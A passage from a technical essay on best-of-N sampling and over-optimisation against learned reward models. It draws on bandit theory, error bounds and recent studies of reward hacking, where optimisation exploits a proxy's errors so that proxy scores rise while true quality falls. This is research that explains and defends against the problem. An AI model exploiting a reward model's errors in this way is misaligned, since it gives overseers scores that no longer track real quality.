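readings, where m is the mass of the near-optimal region and the integral runs over the reservoir's arms with shortfalls s above ε. The factor 1/m is the number of candidates that a noise-free search would need, and the integral is the average number of readings per candidate. Under the power law with b above 2, the integral is at most b/(b − 2), or 1.25 for b = 10. A learner that measured every candidate to an accuracy of 0.01 would need about 10,000 readings for each.

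The successive halving algorithm achieves this. It draws many arms, reads each once and discards the worse half. It then doubles the number of readings for each survivor and repeats until one arm is left. An unlucky reading can eliminate a good arm, but the share of good arms among the survivors tends to rise.

Some reservoirs do require the larger number of readings. If nearly every arm has a shortfall just above ε, the learner needs about 1/ε² readings to reject each one. *Asymptotically Optimal Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2023) gives a guarantee of this size for any reservoir. Its algorithm finds an arm within ε of the top fraction η after about 1/(ηε²) readings, ignoring logarithmic factors.

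A reward model's scores carry no such noise, so best-of-N needs to score each answer only once, and the noise-free law applies to proxy reward unchanged. Repeated scoring would be needed if human raters, who disagree with one another, scored the answers instead. Carpentier and Valko also proved that a learner can estimate b from its own samples accurately enough that it doesn't need to know b in advance. A set of sampled answers and their scores is therefore enough to estimate b for a reward model.

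### Opposite effects of a large region

To compare the two kinds of search, we need draws and distances in the same space. We assume uniform draws in d dimensions, a reward with Lipschitz constant 1, and a near-optimal region with a volume of about ε^b. We want to find the region's packing number at spacing ε.

Balls of radius ε/2 around the packed points do not overlap, and by the Lipschitz condition every point inside them has a shortfall of at most 1.5ε. They therefore fit inside a slightly larger near-optimal region. Each ball has a volume of about ε^d, so there can be at most about ε^b/ε^d = ε^(−(d−b)) of them. There cannot be far fewer either, because if we have placed as many points as possible, balls of radius ε around them cover the region. Bachoc and colleagues proved both bounds for domains without isolated points or infinitely sharp corners. The relation found earlier for simple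 peaks therefore holds more generally:

d_z = d − b.

If the reward has an exact plateau, the relation holds for the near-optimality dimension but not for the zooming dimension.

Without noise, random sampling costs about 1 divided by the region's volume, while the distance-based bound is about the volume divided by ε^d. A larger region therefore makes random search cheaper and distance-based search dearer. The product of the two costs is always about ε^(−d), the number of points in a full grid. In two dimensions with ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the costs are:

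| Shape of the peak | b | Random draws | Distance-based evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 2 | 10,000 | of order log(1/ε) |
| Quadratic | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Flatter (fourth power) | 0.5 | 10 | 1,000 |

A larger near-optimal region reduces the number of evaluations that random sampling needs, because a sample only has to land somewhere in the region. The distance-based count increases, because it also includes the evaluations needed to check the rest of the region for a better point.

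By this count, distances help when d − b is smaller than b, or in other words when b exceeds d/2.

A similar reversal occurs in noisy problems. Carpentier and Valko report results from Berry and colleagues and from Wang, Audibert and Munos that a learner that ignores positions has total regret over T rounds of about √T if b is at most 1 and about T^(b/(b+1)) if b is larger. For the quadratic peak in two dimensions, this regret is therefore about √T, while the zooming bound gives T^(2/3). For the cone, the regret is about T^(2/3) and the zooming bound gives √T. The guarantee for the learner that ignores positions depends on the power law holding at every small ε, which rules out a narrow hidden bump, whereas the zooming bound allows for such bumps.

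### LIPO

*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (Malherbe and Vayatis, 2017) combines random sampling with distances in an algorithm called LIPO, which draws points uniformly at random. Before evaluating a point x, LIPO calculates the highest value that the Lipschitz condition allows there, which is the smallest value of f(x_i) + L·distance(x, x_i) over the points x_i evaluated so far. If this bound is below the best value found, LIPO discards x. Otherwise it evaluates f(x).

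If L bounds the slope, LIPO is at least as likely as pure random search to reach any given target value within n evaluations. LIPO discards only points that could not have beaten the current best, so its best value after n evaluations is the best among all the points it has drawn, and it has drawn at least n.

LIPO is much faster than random search on many functions. For a peak that falls off as the distance to the power a, with a above 1, random search has a shortfall of about n^(−a/d), which is the N^(−1/b) law with b = d/a. Malherbe and Vayatis state a rate of about n^(−a²/(d(a−1))) for LIPO. At these rates, for the quadratic peak in two dimensions, LIPO needs about 10 evaluations to reach a shortfall of 0.01, compared with 100 for random search. LIPO can need fewer than the 100 distance-based evaluations in the table because it doesn't certify its answer. For a cone, its shortfall shrinks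 exponentially with n.

However, LIPO reduces the number of evaluations, not the number of draws. It still has to draw about ε^(−b) points before one lands in the near-optimal region. With a language model, drawing a point means generating a whole answer, which usually takes more computation than scoring it. If we ran LIPO on M drafts from the reference policy, with a valid distance and a valid L, it would return the same draft as best-of-M, with fewer calls to the reward model and the same optimisation pressure. Methods such as the zooming algorithm choose the location of the next point, but there is no simple way to make a language model generate the text at a given location.

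### Why the constants matter for text

The threshold b > d/2 ignores constants that can grow exponentially with d. Under uniform sampling, b cannot exceed d for a Lipschitz reward, because the near-optimal region always contains a ball of radius ε/L, or a fixed share of one at the edge of the space. A reward with b = 50 therefore needs a space of at least 50 dimensions. So the prompts on which random sampling works worst, and where distances would help most, also have the largest constants. Software usually compares texts by converting each into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so d could be far higher than 50 unless the texts occupy only a small part of that space.

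The constants are enormous even in ten dimensions. For a cone whose height depends on the largest coordinate, Malherbe and Vayatis's bound only guarantees that LIPO reduces the shortfall by a factor of 2.7 for every 10^22 or more evaluations. Random sampling reaches a shortfall of 0.01 on such a cone in about 10^17 draws. At that accuracy, the exponential rate is therefore a weaker guarantee for LIPO than the result that it does no worse than random search. Bachoc and colleagues' upper and lower bounds on the packing count differ by a factor of at least 128^d, or about 10^21 in ten dimensions.

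These constants may be much too pessimistic. Malherbe and Vayatis warn that theirs are not necessarily optimal, and their lower bound for the cone grows only in proportion to d. But the existing theorems do not guarantee a practical gain from using distances in a high-dimensional space. In the worst case, the exponent does not improve either. If we know only that the function is L-Lipschitz, no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall that shrinks faster than n^(−1/d), and random sampling achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors.

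High dimension also makes L hard to estimate. When L is unknown, a variant called AdaLIPO estimates it as the steepest slope between any two evaluated points. It chooses a fixed share of its points at random to improve the estimate. In high dimensions, two random points are almost always far apart, so the slope between them is usually well below the maximum. Malherbe and Vayatis show that the number of evaluations needed for a good estimate can grow exponentially with d. If the estimate is too low, the algorithm may discard the best point without evaluating it.

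### Comparing the learner with an average

Random sampling can miss an excellent point when the loss is not continuous, because a single point can have zero probability of being drawn. *Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (Krishnamurthy, Langford and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a learner picks a number a between 0 and 1 to minimise its loss. The loss is 0.25 + 1.5·|a − 0.5| everywhere except at one unknown point, where it is 0.1. No learner can find that point in finitely many rounds, so regret against the best choice grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

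They solve this by changing the standard of comparison. For a chosen bandwidth h, they replace each choice a with a random choice from the band between a − h and a + h. Smoothed regret compares the learner's losses with those of the best band. The exceptional point has no effect on the average over a band, so the best band in the example is centred on 0.5, where the learner can find it.

Against this standard, the learner can keep its regret to about √(T/h) without assuming continuity. The usual bound for K separate choices is about √(KT), so 1/h takes the place of K. If the loss is Lipschitz, averaging over a band changes it by at most Lh. Ordinary regret is then at most about √(T/h) + TLh, and the best choice of h gives T^(2/3)·L^(1/3), which is the rate of a fixed grid in one dimension.

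The bound also depends on the shape of the loss. For a simple V-shaped loss, it falls to about √T + 1/h, because few bands are nearly as good as the best one. With a million rounds and h = 0.01, that is 1,100 instead of 10,000. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also considered a learner that has to do well for every bandwidth at once. If its regret must grow no faster than √T, the best possible guarantee is about √T/h, or 100,000 for the same T and h.

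The bands still depend on a distance. *Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret* (2022) avoids this by using a base distribution over choices. It compares the learner with every distribution that makes no choice more than 1/h times as likely as the base distribution does. If the base is the reference policy, the best of these distributions is the reference policy restricted to its best fraction h of outputs. By the rule for conditioning, this restriction requires log(1/h) nats of pressure.

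Best-of-N is one of these competitors for h = 1/N, because N draws can make an output at most N times as likely. Under the power law, the strongest competitor has an average shortfall of b/(b+1) · N^(−1/b), which shrinks at the same rate as best-of-N's. For b = 2 and N = 100, the strongest competitor's shortfall is 0.07 at 4.61 nats, and best-of-N's is 0.09 at 3.62 nats. If the reference policy gives an output probability p, that output can make up at most a share p/h of any competitor, so one very rare output has little effect on the standard, however high its score.

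## What smoothness would guarantee when the score is a learned proxy

A bandit learner measures the function it is trying to maximise. Kang, Hsieh and Lee (2023), in *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions*, model an uncorrupted reading as the mean reward at the chosen point plus a random error that averages to zero, and they define regret using the same mean reward. Podimata and Slivkins (2020), in *Adaptive Discretization for Adversarial Lipschitz Bandits*, let an adversary choose a different reward function for each round, but they still judge the learner on the rewards it collects.

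A frozen reward model, whose weights no longer change, repeats the same error each time it scores an output, so averaging its scores does not reduce the error. If it scores an output 0.2 too high, the average of 10,000 readings is still 0.2 too high. With random noise, averaging 10,000 readings would reduce a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.005.

A bandit algorithm that searched a smooth learned proxy would still satisfy its regret bound, but the bound would apply to proxy reward. The analogy with over-optimisation fails mainly because bandit regret involves only one function, while in over-optimisation the proxy reward rises as the true reward falls.

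### Fresh and frozen feedback

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback in practice. They trained one small language model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in alignment research. A stronger model stood in for the human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the plans.

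They then used an unchanged copy of each small model as the grader. The expert's scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred training steps. At their peak, they had risen by only 8% of the possible gain for stories and 39% for plans. These graders do give varying scores to the same text, so averaging repeated grades helps a little. In later runs with improved grading instructions, Ye and Benton averaged six grades per story. This reduced the variance and brought the grades closer to the expert's, but over-optimisation still occurred.

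Fresh feedback worked much better. Every few hundred steps, Ye and Benton collected the expert's written comments on the model's latest outputs and fine-tuned the grader on them, which recovered 80% to 100% of the gain. But when the grader learned only from the expert's fresh numerical scores, over-optimisation returned within 200 steps of every update. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and their expert is a language model, so the percentages are rough.

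### A small error everywhere

Smoothness can still limit the damage from a frozen proxy. Let r be the true reward and p the proxy reward, and suppose that they differ by at most η on every output. Let x be an output whose proxy reward is within ε of the highest, and let y be the output with the highest true reward. Then:

- r(x) ≥ p(x) − η, because the proxy is accurate to η at x.
- p(x) ≥ p(y) − ε, because x nearly maximises the proxy.
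- p(y) ≥ r(y) − η, because the proxy is accurate to η at y.

Together these give r(x) ≥ r(y) − (ε + 2η), so the true shortfall of x is at most ε + 2η. If η is 0.05, an output with the highest possible proxy reward has a true shortfall of at most 0.1, whichever algorithm found it. This is an elementary derivation, not a published finding about language models.

The 2η bound cannot be improved. Suppose two outputs have true rewards of 1 and 0.9, and the proxy gives both 0.95. The slightest further error could make the proxy rank the worse output higher. Over-optimisation is therefore still possible, but limited in size. The same three steps work for averages over a policy's outputs, so if the average proxy reward has not fallen, the average true reward has fallen by at most 2η.

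*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that preference data cannot reveal an error that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Such an error does not change which answer scores highest, so we can subtract the best constant from the errors for each prompt before measuring η. This makes η half the difference between the highest and lowest errors.

A small η is sufficient but not necessary for good results. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial according to their effect on reinforcement learning. For example, a proxy that scores mediocre outputs too low can speed up learning by steering the policy away from them.

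### Accuracy between labelled examples

Nobody can check a reward model on every possible output, so a bound on η has to come from a limited set of labelled ones. The Lipschitz condition makes this possible. Suppose that the proxy is accurate to η₀ on the labelled outputs and that every other output lies within a distance ρ of a labelled one. Between an output and its nearest labelled neighbour, the true reward changes by at most Lρ and the proxy by at most L_proxy·ρ. Therefore

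η ≤ η₀ + (L + L_proxy)·ρ.

If both slopes are at most 1, η₀ is 0.02 and ρ is 0.05, then η is at most 0.12, and the proxy's best output has a true shortfall of at most 0.24.

The number of labels this requires grows exponentially with dimension. If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, a ball of radius 0.05 is a cube with sides of 0.1, so covering the unit cube in D dimensions takes 10^D labelled points. That is 100 points in two dimensions and ten billion in ten. Ye and Benton's largest initial set of graded stories had 20,000 items, enough for four dimensions but not five. In a hundred dimensions, one point at the centre covers the cube at radius 0.5, and a million points cannot bring the radius below about 0.44.

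Each comparison in preference data also gives only a choice between two points, not the reward at either one. The probability of that choice depends on the difference between the two rewards, so reaching a small η₀ takes many comparisons.

We can sharpen the bound by looking at only two outputs. Suppose that the proxy scores b at least as high as a, and that their distances from the nearest labelled outputs are s_b and s_a. Switching from a to b then lowers the true reward by at most

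2η₀ + (L + L_proxy)·(s_a + s_b).

With the same slopes and η₀ as before, true reward could fall by 0.8 only if s_a + s_b were at least 0.38, so at least one of the outputs would be 0.19 or more from every labelled example. If a reward model fits its labelled data well, severe over-optimisation therefore requires outputs far from those data, a very steep reward, or both. This too is an elementary derivation, and applying it to a real reward model would require measuring distance and steepness.

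The steep function could be the true reward. Changing one digit can make a correct answer to a maths problem wrong, so the true reward is very steep under any distance that counts changed characters. A smooth proxy would not help in that case.

Covering the outputs that matter, including those that optimisation will produce, would be enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes reward hacking as a shift from the responses in the preference data to those of the optimised policy, with optimisation safer when the data cover the policy's responses. But nobody knows in advance which outputs the optimiser will produce. Fresh feedback during training partly solves this, because it labels the current policy's outputs.

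An experiment in *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) complicates the link between distance and error. It studied policies trained with direct preference optimisation, which fits a language model to preference pairs without a separate reward model. Policies trained with a higher β, which discourages drift from the reference policy more strongly, produced responses closer to the centre of the reward model's training data, yet the scores that several versions of the reward model gave those responses varied more. This is consistent with the covering bound, which uses the distance to the nearest labelled example, because a response can be close to the average of the training data and far from every item in it. But it shows that distance to the centre, though convenient to measure, can be a misleading sign of reward-model error.

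### Errors in directions the data miss

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) analyses a simple model in which the data leave some directions in feature space entirely uncovered. Each output is a list of d numerical features drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The true reward is a weighted sum of features that lie in a subspace V with far fewer than d dimensions. The proxy is another weighted sum that agrees with the true reward on V but gives arbitrary weight to the remaining directions, which don't affect the true reward.

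This is a special case of the covering argument. An output's distance from V is the size of its component outside V, and the proxy's error is at most that distance times the proxy's slope in directions outside V.

Let a be the standard deviation of the proxy's error divided by that of the true reward. Yu and colleagues' formula implies that best-of-N raises the true reward above the reference policy's average by a fraction 1/√(1 + a²) of the gain a perfect scorer would achieve with the same N drafts. This fraction is 71% for a = 1 and 32% for a = 3, for every N. The true reward still rises with N, so the proxy's error reduces the gain but does not cause over-optimisation.

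The calculation treats the error as uncorrelated with the true reward. If the two were negatively correlated strongly enough, the winner's average true reward would fall from the second draft onwards. But in a linear Gaussian model that average is a constant times the average maximum of N standard Gaussian draws, so it cannot rise first and fall later. A rise followed by a fall requires a departure from this model, such as errors with heavier tails.

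Their remedy, pessimism, lowers an output's score in proportion to how unfamiliar the output is. In the linear model, a large enough penalty on the distance from V keeps the average loss relative to the best draft below a limit that does not depend on N. The attainable reward grows like √(2 log N), so the fraction lost tends to zero. It does so slowly, because doubling the attainable reward requires raising N to the fourth power.

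Pessimism also works with the general covering bound. Let w(x) be η₀ + (L + L_proxy)·s, where s is the distance from x to the nearest labelled output. Then p(x) − w(x) is a lower bound on the true reward. If we choose the output that maximises this bound, its true reward is at most 2w(y) below that of any other candidate y. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the data cover the good outputs, not on how well they cover exploits.

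Nobody knows V for a real reward model, so Yu and colleagues used a second network to measure how unfamiliar a response is. They trained it to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses to training problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. A large prediction error marks a response as unusual. They tested the penalty on new GSM8K problems, the harder maths problems of MATH-500 and the mixed reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard, using a three-billion-parameter language model and up to 512 drafts. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, in per cent.

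| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
| Proxy reward with penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

The penalty removed most of the fall on GSM8K. On the other two tasks, choosing the most familiar response without using the proxy reward worked better than combining the two. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that did not follow the required format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

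Accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 81.0% when the second network predicted the reward model's own features, but never exceeded 74.9% when it predicted those of a randomly initialised network. Making the predictor more accurate did not improve the results, because it then also reproduced the features of unusual responses.

These results support penalising unfamiliar outputs, but they do not test the covering bound directly. Yu and colleagues trained the second network on the language model's responses rather than the reward model's labelled data. Their penalty therefore measures distance from typical outputs, on which the reward model may be inaccurate.

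### An error envelope in KL divergence

Another approach measures distance between policies instead of texts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) defines the proxy gap of a policy as its average proxy reward minus its average true reward. An error envelope is a function that bounds the size of this gap for every policy at a given KL divergence from the reference policy. If such an envelope exists and never decreases, limiting the divergence also limits the gap.

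Wahi gives a concrete version for a proxy whose errors all lie in an interval of width M. A policy at a divergence of K nats from the reference policy has a gap that differs from the reference policy's by at most M·√(K/2). For best-of-2, where K is 0.19, this is 0.31M. For best-of-N, the bound reaches M at about N = 20 and adds nothing beyond that, because the gap can never change by more than M.

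A policy further from the reference can have a smaller gap. In Wahi's counterexample, the reference policy chooses equally among three worthless outputs, and the proxy wrongly gives the second one a reward of 1, so the reference policy has a gap of 0.33. A policy that chooses the second output 40% of the time is only 0.013 nats from the reference and has a gap of 0.40. Another policy, 0.28 nats away, shifts towards the first output and has a gap of 0.15.

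Where the proxy errs also determines the shape of the curve. Wahi computed best-of-N exactly for five outputs whose true reward averaged 0.31 under the reference policy. When the proxy overrated two rare outputs, the true reward rose to 0.68 and then fell towards 0.10 as N increased. When it overrated the most common output, which was worthless, the true reward fell from the start.

Wahi reports no new experiments on language models and calls validating an envelope for a real evaluator "a separate empirical problem". An envelope fitted to one method might fail for another, because two policies at the same divergence can favour entirely different outputs.

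### Bandits with wrong models and corrupted readings

Some bandit papers do allow for errors that averaging cannot remove. In a misspecified linear bandit, the learner assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d features, but the true reward differs from the best such sum by up to η. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) cites a lower bound on regret over T rounds of order d√T + η√d·T, where the last term comes from the misspecification. Dividing by T leaves a minimum average loss of about η√d per round, however long the learner continues. For η = 0.01 and d = 100, this minimum is about 0.1.

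*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) considers an algorithm with the best possible regret on truly linear problems, of order d√T. To keep regret that low on a linear problem with about √T arms, it can play the average bad arm only a few times. If we raise the reward of just one rarely played arm until it is the best, so that the problem is no longer linear, the algorithm will probably not detect the change, and its regret will grow in proportion to T.

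These learners still receive readings of the true reward, so they can ignore the features and test every arm separately. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) shows that when the misspecification is large relative to the gap between the best arms, regret grows linearly until the number of rounds is comparable to the number of arms. After that, an ordinary bandit algorithm can keep regret growing only logarithmically. A language model has too many possible texts to test each one, and a learner that sees only a frozen proxy could not learn the true rewards this way even in principle.

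A learner that knows a bound on the error can allow for it. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) widens the confidence radius by √d times that bound. Without a bound, knowing that the reward is roughly linear is effectively no help. Developers of reward models are usually in this position, because they do not know η.

Kang and colleagues studied Lipschitz bandits in which an adversary sees which point the learner has chosen and alters the reading, by at most C in total over T rounds. Their modified zooming algorithm is given C and adds C/n to the confidence radius of a point with n readings. This corruption adds at most about C^(1/(d_z+1))·T^(d_z/(d_z+1)) to its regret, and they prove that on some problems no algorithm can avoid a regret of this order.

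A simple count gives the same formula. Suppose the best point beats its rivals by Δ and could be in any of Δ^(−d_z) places. The adversary can hide that advantage for C/Δ readings, so to find the best point the learner must take that many readings in every place, or C·Δ^(−(d_z+1)) in total. If T is smaller than this total, the learner may lose Δ in every round. Setting the total equal to T gives Δ = (C/T)^(1/(d_z+1)).

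If the corruption averages η per round, then C = ηT and the floor on the loss per round becomes η^(1/(d_z+1)). For η = 0.01, this floor is 0.1 when d_z is 1 and 0.32 when d_z is 3. Here a higher zooming dimension increases the damage from a faulty score, because the adversary can hide the best point among more nearly optimal ones.

A frozen proxy with an error of at most η on every output also stays within a corruption budget of ηT, but its floor is only 2η, or 0.02. The corruption bound is worse because the adversary can concentrate its corruption on the few readings that matter. A bound on the average error is therefore a much weaker guarantee than a bound on the error of every output, and reward models are usually tested on their average accuracy over held-out comparisons.

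The floor can disappear if the proxy is most accurate near the top. In *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) let the error at each point be as large as a fraction ρ of its shortfall from the maximum, so the approximation has the same maximum as the true function. They prove that regret can be kept to growth like √T as long as ρ is at most of order 1/√d, even if the linear model is badly wrong about poor choices.

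The same condition would protect a frozen proxy. If the error is at most ρ times the true shortfall, an output within ε of the proxy's maximum has a true shortfall of at most ε/(1 − ρ), which tends to zero with ε. However, the condition requires the greatest accuracy on the outputs that are hardest to collect. If the near-optimal region has mass ε^b with b = 10, only one draw in ten billion from the reference policy comes within 0.1 of the maximum, so preference data sampled from that policy would almost never include one.

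## Theorems on selecting the top score when the proxy errs

An error in the proxy matters to best-of-N only if it affects outputs near the top of the score ranking. Several theorems describe the true reward of those outputs without using a distance between texts.

### True reward at each score rank

Let Q(u) be the average true reward of outputs with rank u by proxy reward, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as before. Since the winner's rank has density N·u^(N−1), its average true reward is

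V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues analysed best-of-N using these ranks. Gui and colleagues built a theory of over-optimisation on the formula. The formula depends only on ranks, so applying any increasing function to the scores does not change its result.

An extra draft changes the result only if it outscores the current leader. The gain from draft N + 1 is therefore the sum of the rises and falls in Q, each weighted by u^N·(1 − u), the probability that the leader ranks below u and the new draft above it. This weight peaks at u = N/(N+1), so the gain from the hundredth draft depends mostly on how Q changes around the 99th percentile.

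From this, Gui and colleagues prove that V has no more turning points than Q. If Q never falls, more drafts never hurt on average. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V either does the same or falls from the start, and the first N at which another draft fails to help is the best N overall. The proof adapts Descartes' rule of signs, by which a polynomial has no more positive roots than its coefficients have sign changes. The rises and falls of Q take the place of the coefficients.

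Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that V either moves in one direction or turns exactly once for any bounded true reward. This does not hold in general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs ranked between the 90th and 99th percentiles and for the top 0.01%, and 0 otherwise. Then V is 0.09 for one draft, 0.70 for 20, 0.10 for 1,000 and almost 1 for 100,000. The theorem does hold when Q itself turns at most once. Otherwise, a fall in true reward at one N does not prove that every larger N is worse.

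Suppose instead that the top 0.01% of outputs by score are all faulty. Best-of-N returns a faulty output whenever the drafts include at least one, which happens 1% of the time at N = 100, 9.5% at N = 1,000 and 63% at N = 10,000. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if two curves Q differ only in the top fraction δ of ranks, the resulting values of V differ by at most Nδ times the range of the true reward. A faulty region of mass δ therefore has little effect until N is about 1/δ.

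Random search also needs about 1/δ draws to reach a region of mass δ, so best-of-N starts to exploit a fault in the proxy's near-optimal region at about the N where it first finds that region. Testing with fewer drafts gives little warning, since a pool of 256 drafts would contain one of the faulty outputs above only 2.5% of the time. A curve measured up to some N cannot rule out a fall at larger N.

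### Light and heavy error tails

Gui and colleagues then ask what shape Q takes if the score is the true reward, which is bounded, plus an error independent of it. Since the proxy is frozen, the error varies between outputs but is the same each time a given output is scored.

A very high score has two possible explanations: a good output or a large error. Suppose that half of all outputs are good, with a true reward of 1, and the rest have a true reward of 0. If p is the density of the error, the odds that an output with score s is good are p(s − 1)/p(s). For three error distributions with scale 1, the probability that the output is good is:

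| Score s | Gaussian | Laplace | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

The Gaussian density falls by a larger factor with each extra unit of error, so error alone becomes a less and less plausible explanation for an extreme score, and Q tends to the highest true reward. The Laplace density falls by the same factor with each extra unit, so all high scores are equally good evidence and Q levels off. Student's t has a heavy tail, with a density that falls only as a power of the error, so an error one unit larger is hardly any less likely than an already large one. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of quality, and Q returns to the average true reward under the reference policy, which Gui and colleagues call the prior mean.

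As N grows, V tends to the same limit as Q. With heavy-tailed errors, some finite N is therefore best, provided that any N beats a random draft. Gui and colleagues calculate that when half the outputs are good, the best N is 5 for Student's t errors with 1 degree of freedom, 11 with 3 degrees and about 23 with 5. Tripling the size of the errors barely changes these values. With Gaussian or Laplace errors, V never falls as N grows, because their log-density is concave.

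Even a small fraction of heavy-tailed errors can change the limit. If one output in a million has a heavy-tailed error and the rest have Gaussian errors, V eventually returns to the prior mean, but the difference from the all-Gaussian case is negligible until N approaches a million.

Gaussian errors never cause over-optimisation in this model, but they make the search very slow. In the example with two kinds of output, best-of-N still returns a bad output about 6% of the time at N = 100 and 1.6% at N = 10,000, whereas a perfect scorer would return one only if all N outputs were bad.

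For a continuous true reward with growth exponent b, Gui and colleagues' formula gives a shortfall of about

bσ/√(2 log N)

for very large N, where σ is the standard deviation of the error. Without error, the shortfall would shrink like N^(−1/b). The growth exponent now only multiplies the shortfall and no longer sets the rate. Halving the shortfall means raising N to the fourth power, for example from a thousand drafts to a trillion.

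### Bad outputs with more variable scores

These results assume that the error is independent of the true reward, and there is no particular reason to expect this of a neural reward model. Gui and colleagues show that if the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation that depends on the true reward, V tends to the reward level with the largest standard deviation, even if that level is the worst.

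This follows from the Gaussian formula. The log-density of a score s at reward level r contains the term −(s − r)²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the error at that level. When s is very large, the term is close to −s²/(2σ²), so it depends much more on σ than on r. For example, if true rewards run from −2 to 1 and the error's standard deviation is proportional to the reward's absolute value, best-of-N eventually returns outputs with a true reward of −2 as N grows.

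*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies the case where every answer is either correct or incorrect. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring correct draft outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. A second draft helps if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. With many drafts, only the upper tails of the two score distributions matter. Because these conditions differ, accuracy can rise and then fall as drafts are added, or fall and then rise.

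The highest of n Gaussian scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. If correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect answers the larger standard deviation, the two maxima meet at about

n* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²)).

For differences of 1 and 0.25, n* is e^8, or about 3,000. Halving the second difference to 0.125 raises n* to about 8 × 10^13.

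Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough crossover scale, not the best N. Suppose half the answers are correct, with scores of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the incorrect answers have scores of mean 0 and standard deviation 1.25. Numerical integration gives a peak accuracy of about 75% near N = 30. Accuracy is still above 60% at N = 3,000 and falls back to 50% only when N is between 40,000 and 50,000. The formula puts the crossover much too low because √(2 log n) overstates the typical maximum. For 3,000 draws it gives 4 standard deviations, but the average maximum is about 3.5.

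### Competing growth exponents

Something similar happens when scores have an upper limit, where the growth exponent of each kind of output's mass determines which kind dominates near the limit. Suppose that good and faulty outputs can both come arbitrarily close to the highest proxy reward, and that within ε of it the good outputs have mass ε³ and the faulty ones 0.001·ε. At ε = 0.3, the good outputs have 90 times the mass of the faulty ones.

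The two masses are equal when ε² = 0.001, or ε ≈ 0.03. The region then has a total mass of about 0.00006, so best-of-N typically reaches it at about N = 16,000. The exact probability that the winner is faulty is:

| N | Faulty winner |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 8% |
| 16,000 | 42% |
| 100,000 | 82% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% |

The faulty outputs eventually get the top score because their mass shrinks more slowly as ε falls, with a growth exponent of 1 compared with 3 for the good ones. Making them a thousand times rarer would only move the crossover to N of about 500 million. Yano and colleagues prove that in the favourable case, where correct answers have the smaller exponent, accuracy tends to 1 and the failure rate falls like a power of N.

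In this example, the growth exponent of the proxy's near-optimal region is close to 3 at large tolerances and close to 1 at small ones. One could measure that change from scores alone. But if the good and faulty outputs swapped places, the scores would have exactly the same distribution, yet more drafts would help. The size of this region is therefore not enough to predict whether over-optimisation will occur. One also has to know which outputs are in it, which requires some labels for true quality.

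### Whether a large region calls for caution

Hsu and colleagues nevertheless propose choosing a selection rule from the scores alone. Their parameter κ equals 1/b, so a large κ means a large near-optimal region, and they argue for more caution when the region is large.

Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a "heavy tail", which is almost the opposite of the usual sense. Their scores lie between 0 and 1, and a heavy tail means that much of the probability lies near 1. For Gui and colleagues, it means that errors have no upper limit and that enormous ones are not especially rare. If scores with a few enormous outliers were rescaled so that the largest was 1, nearly all the others would fall far below it. By Hsu and colleagues' definition, this would tend to look like a light tail, and their method would search more aggressively.

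The method, Best-of-Tails, estimates κ for each prompt from the highest scores, then interpolates between two rules for picking a draft at random. The bold rule weights a draft with score r by exp(r/λ), where λ is a steering temperature. A smaller λ favours high scores more strongly. The cautious rule uses weights that increase only linearly with r. The method moves towards the cautious rule when κ is well above its median across prompts.

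The argument for this relies on an upper bound on the loss of true reward. The bound adds a penalty for the proxy's error and subtracts the gain in proxy reward. The penalty is the proxy's root-mean-square error under the reference policy, multiplied by a distortion factor that measures how unequal the weights are. A rule with a smaller upper bound does not necessarily have a smaller loss, so comparing rules by their bounds is only suggestive.

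Even taken at face value, the comparison does not depend on κ once κ is large, because the bold rule's extra penalty and extra gain are both proportional to 1/κ. It depends only on the temperature and the error. By Hsu and colleagues' formulas, the bold rule has the better bound at λ = 0.5 if the root-mean-square error is below 0.26, and at λ = 0.1 if the error is below 0.018.

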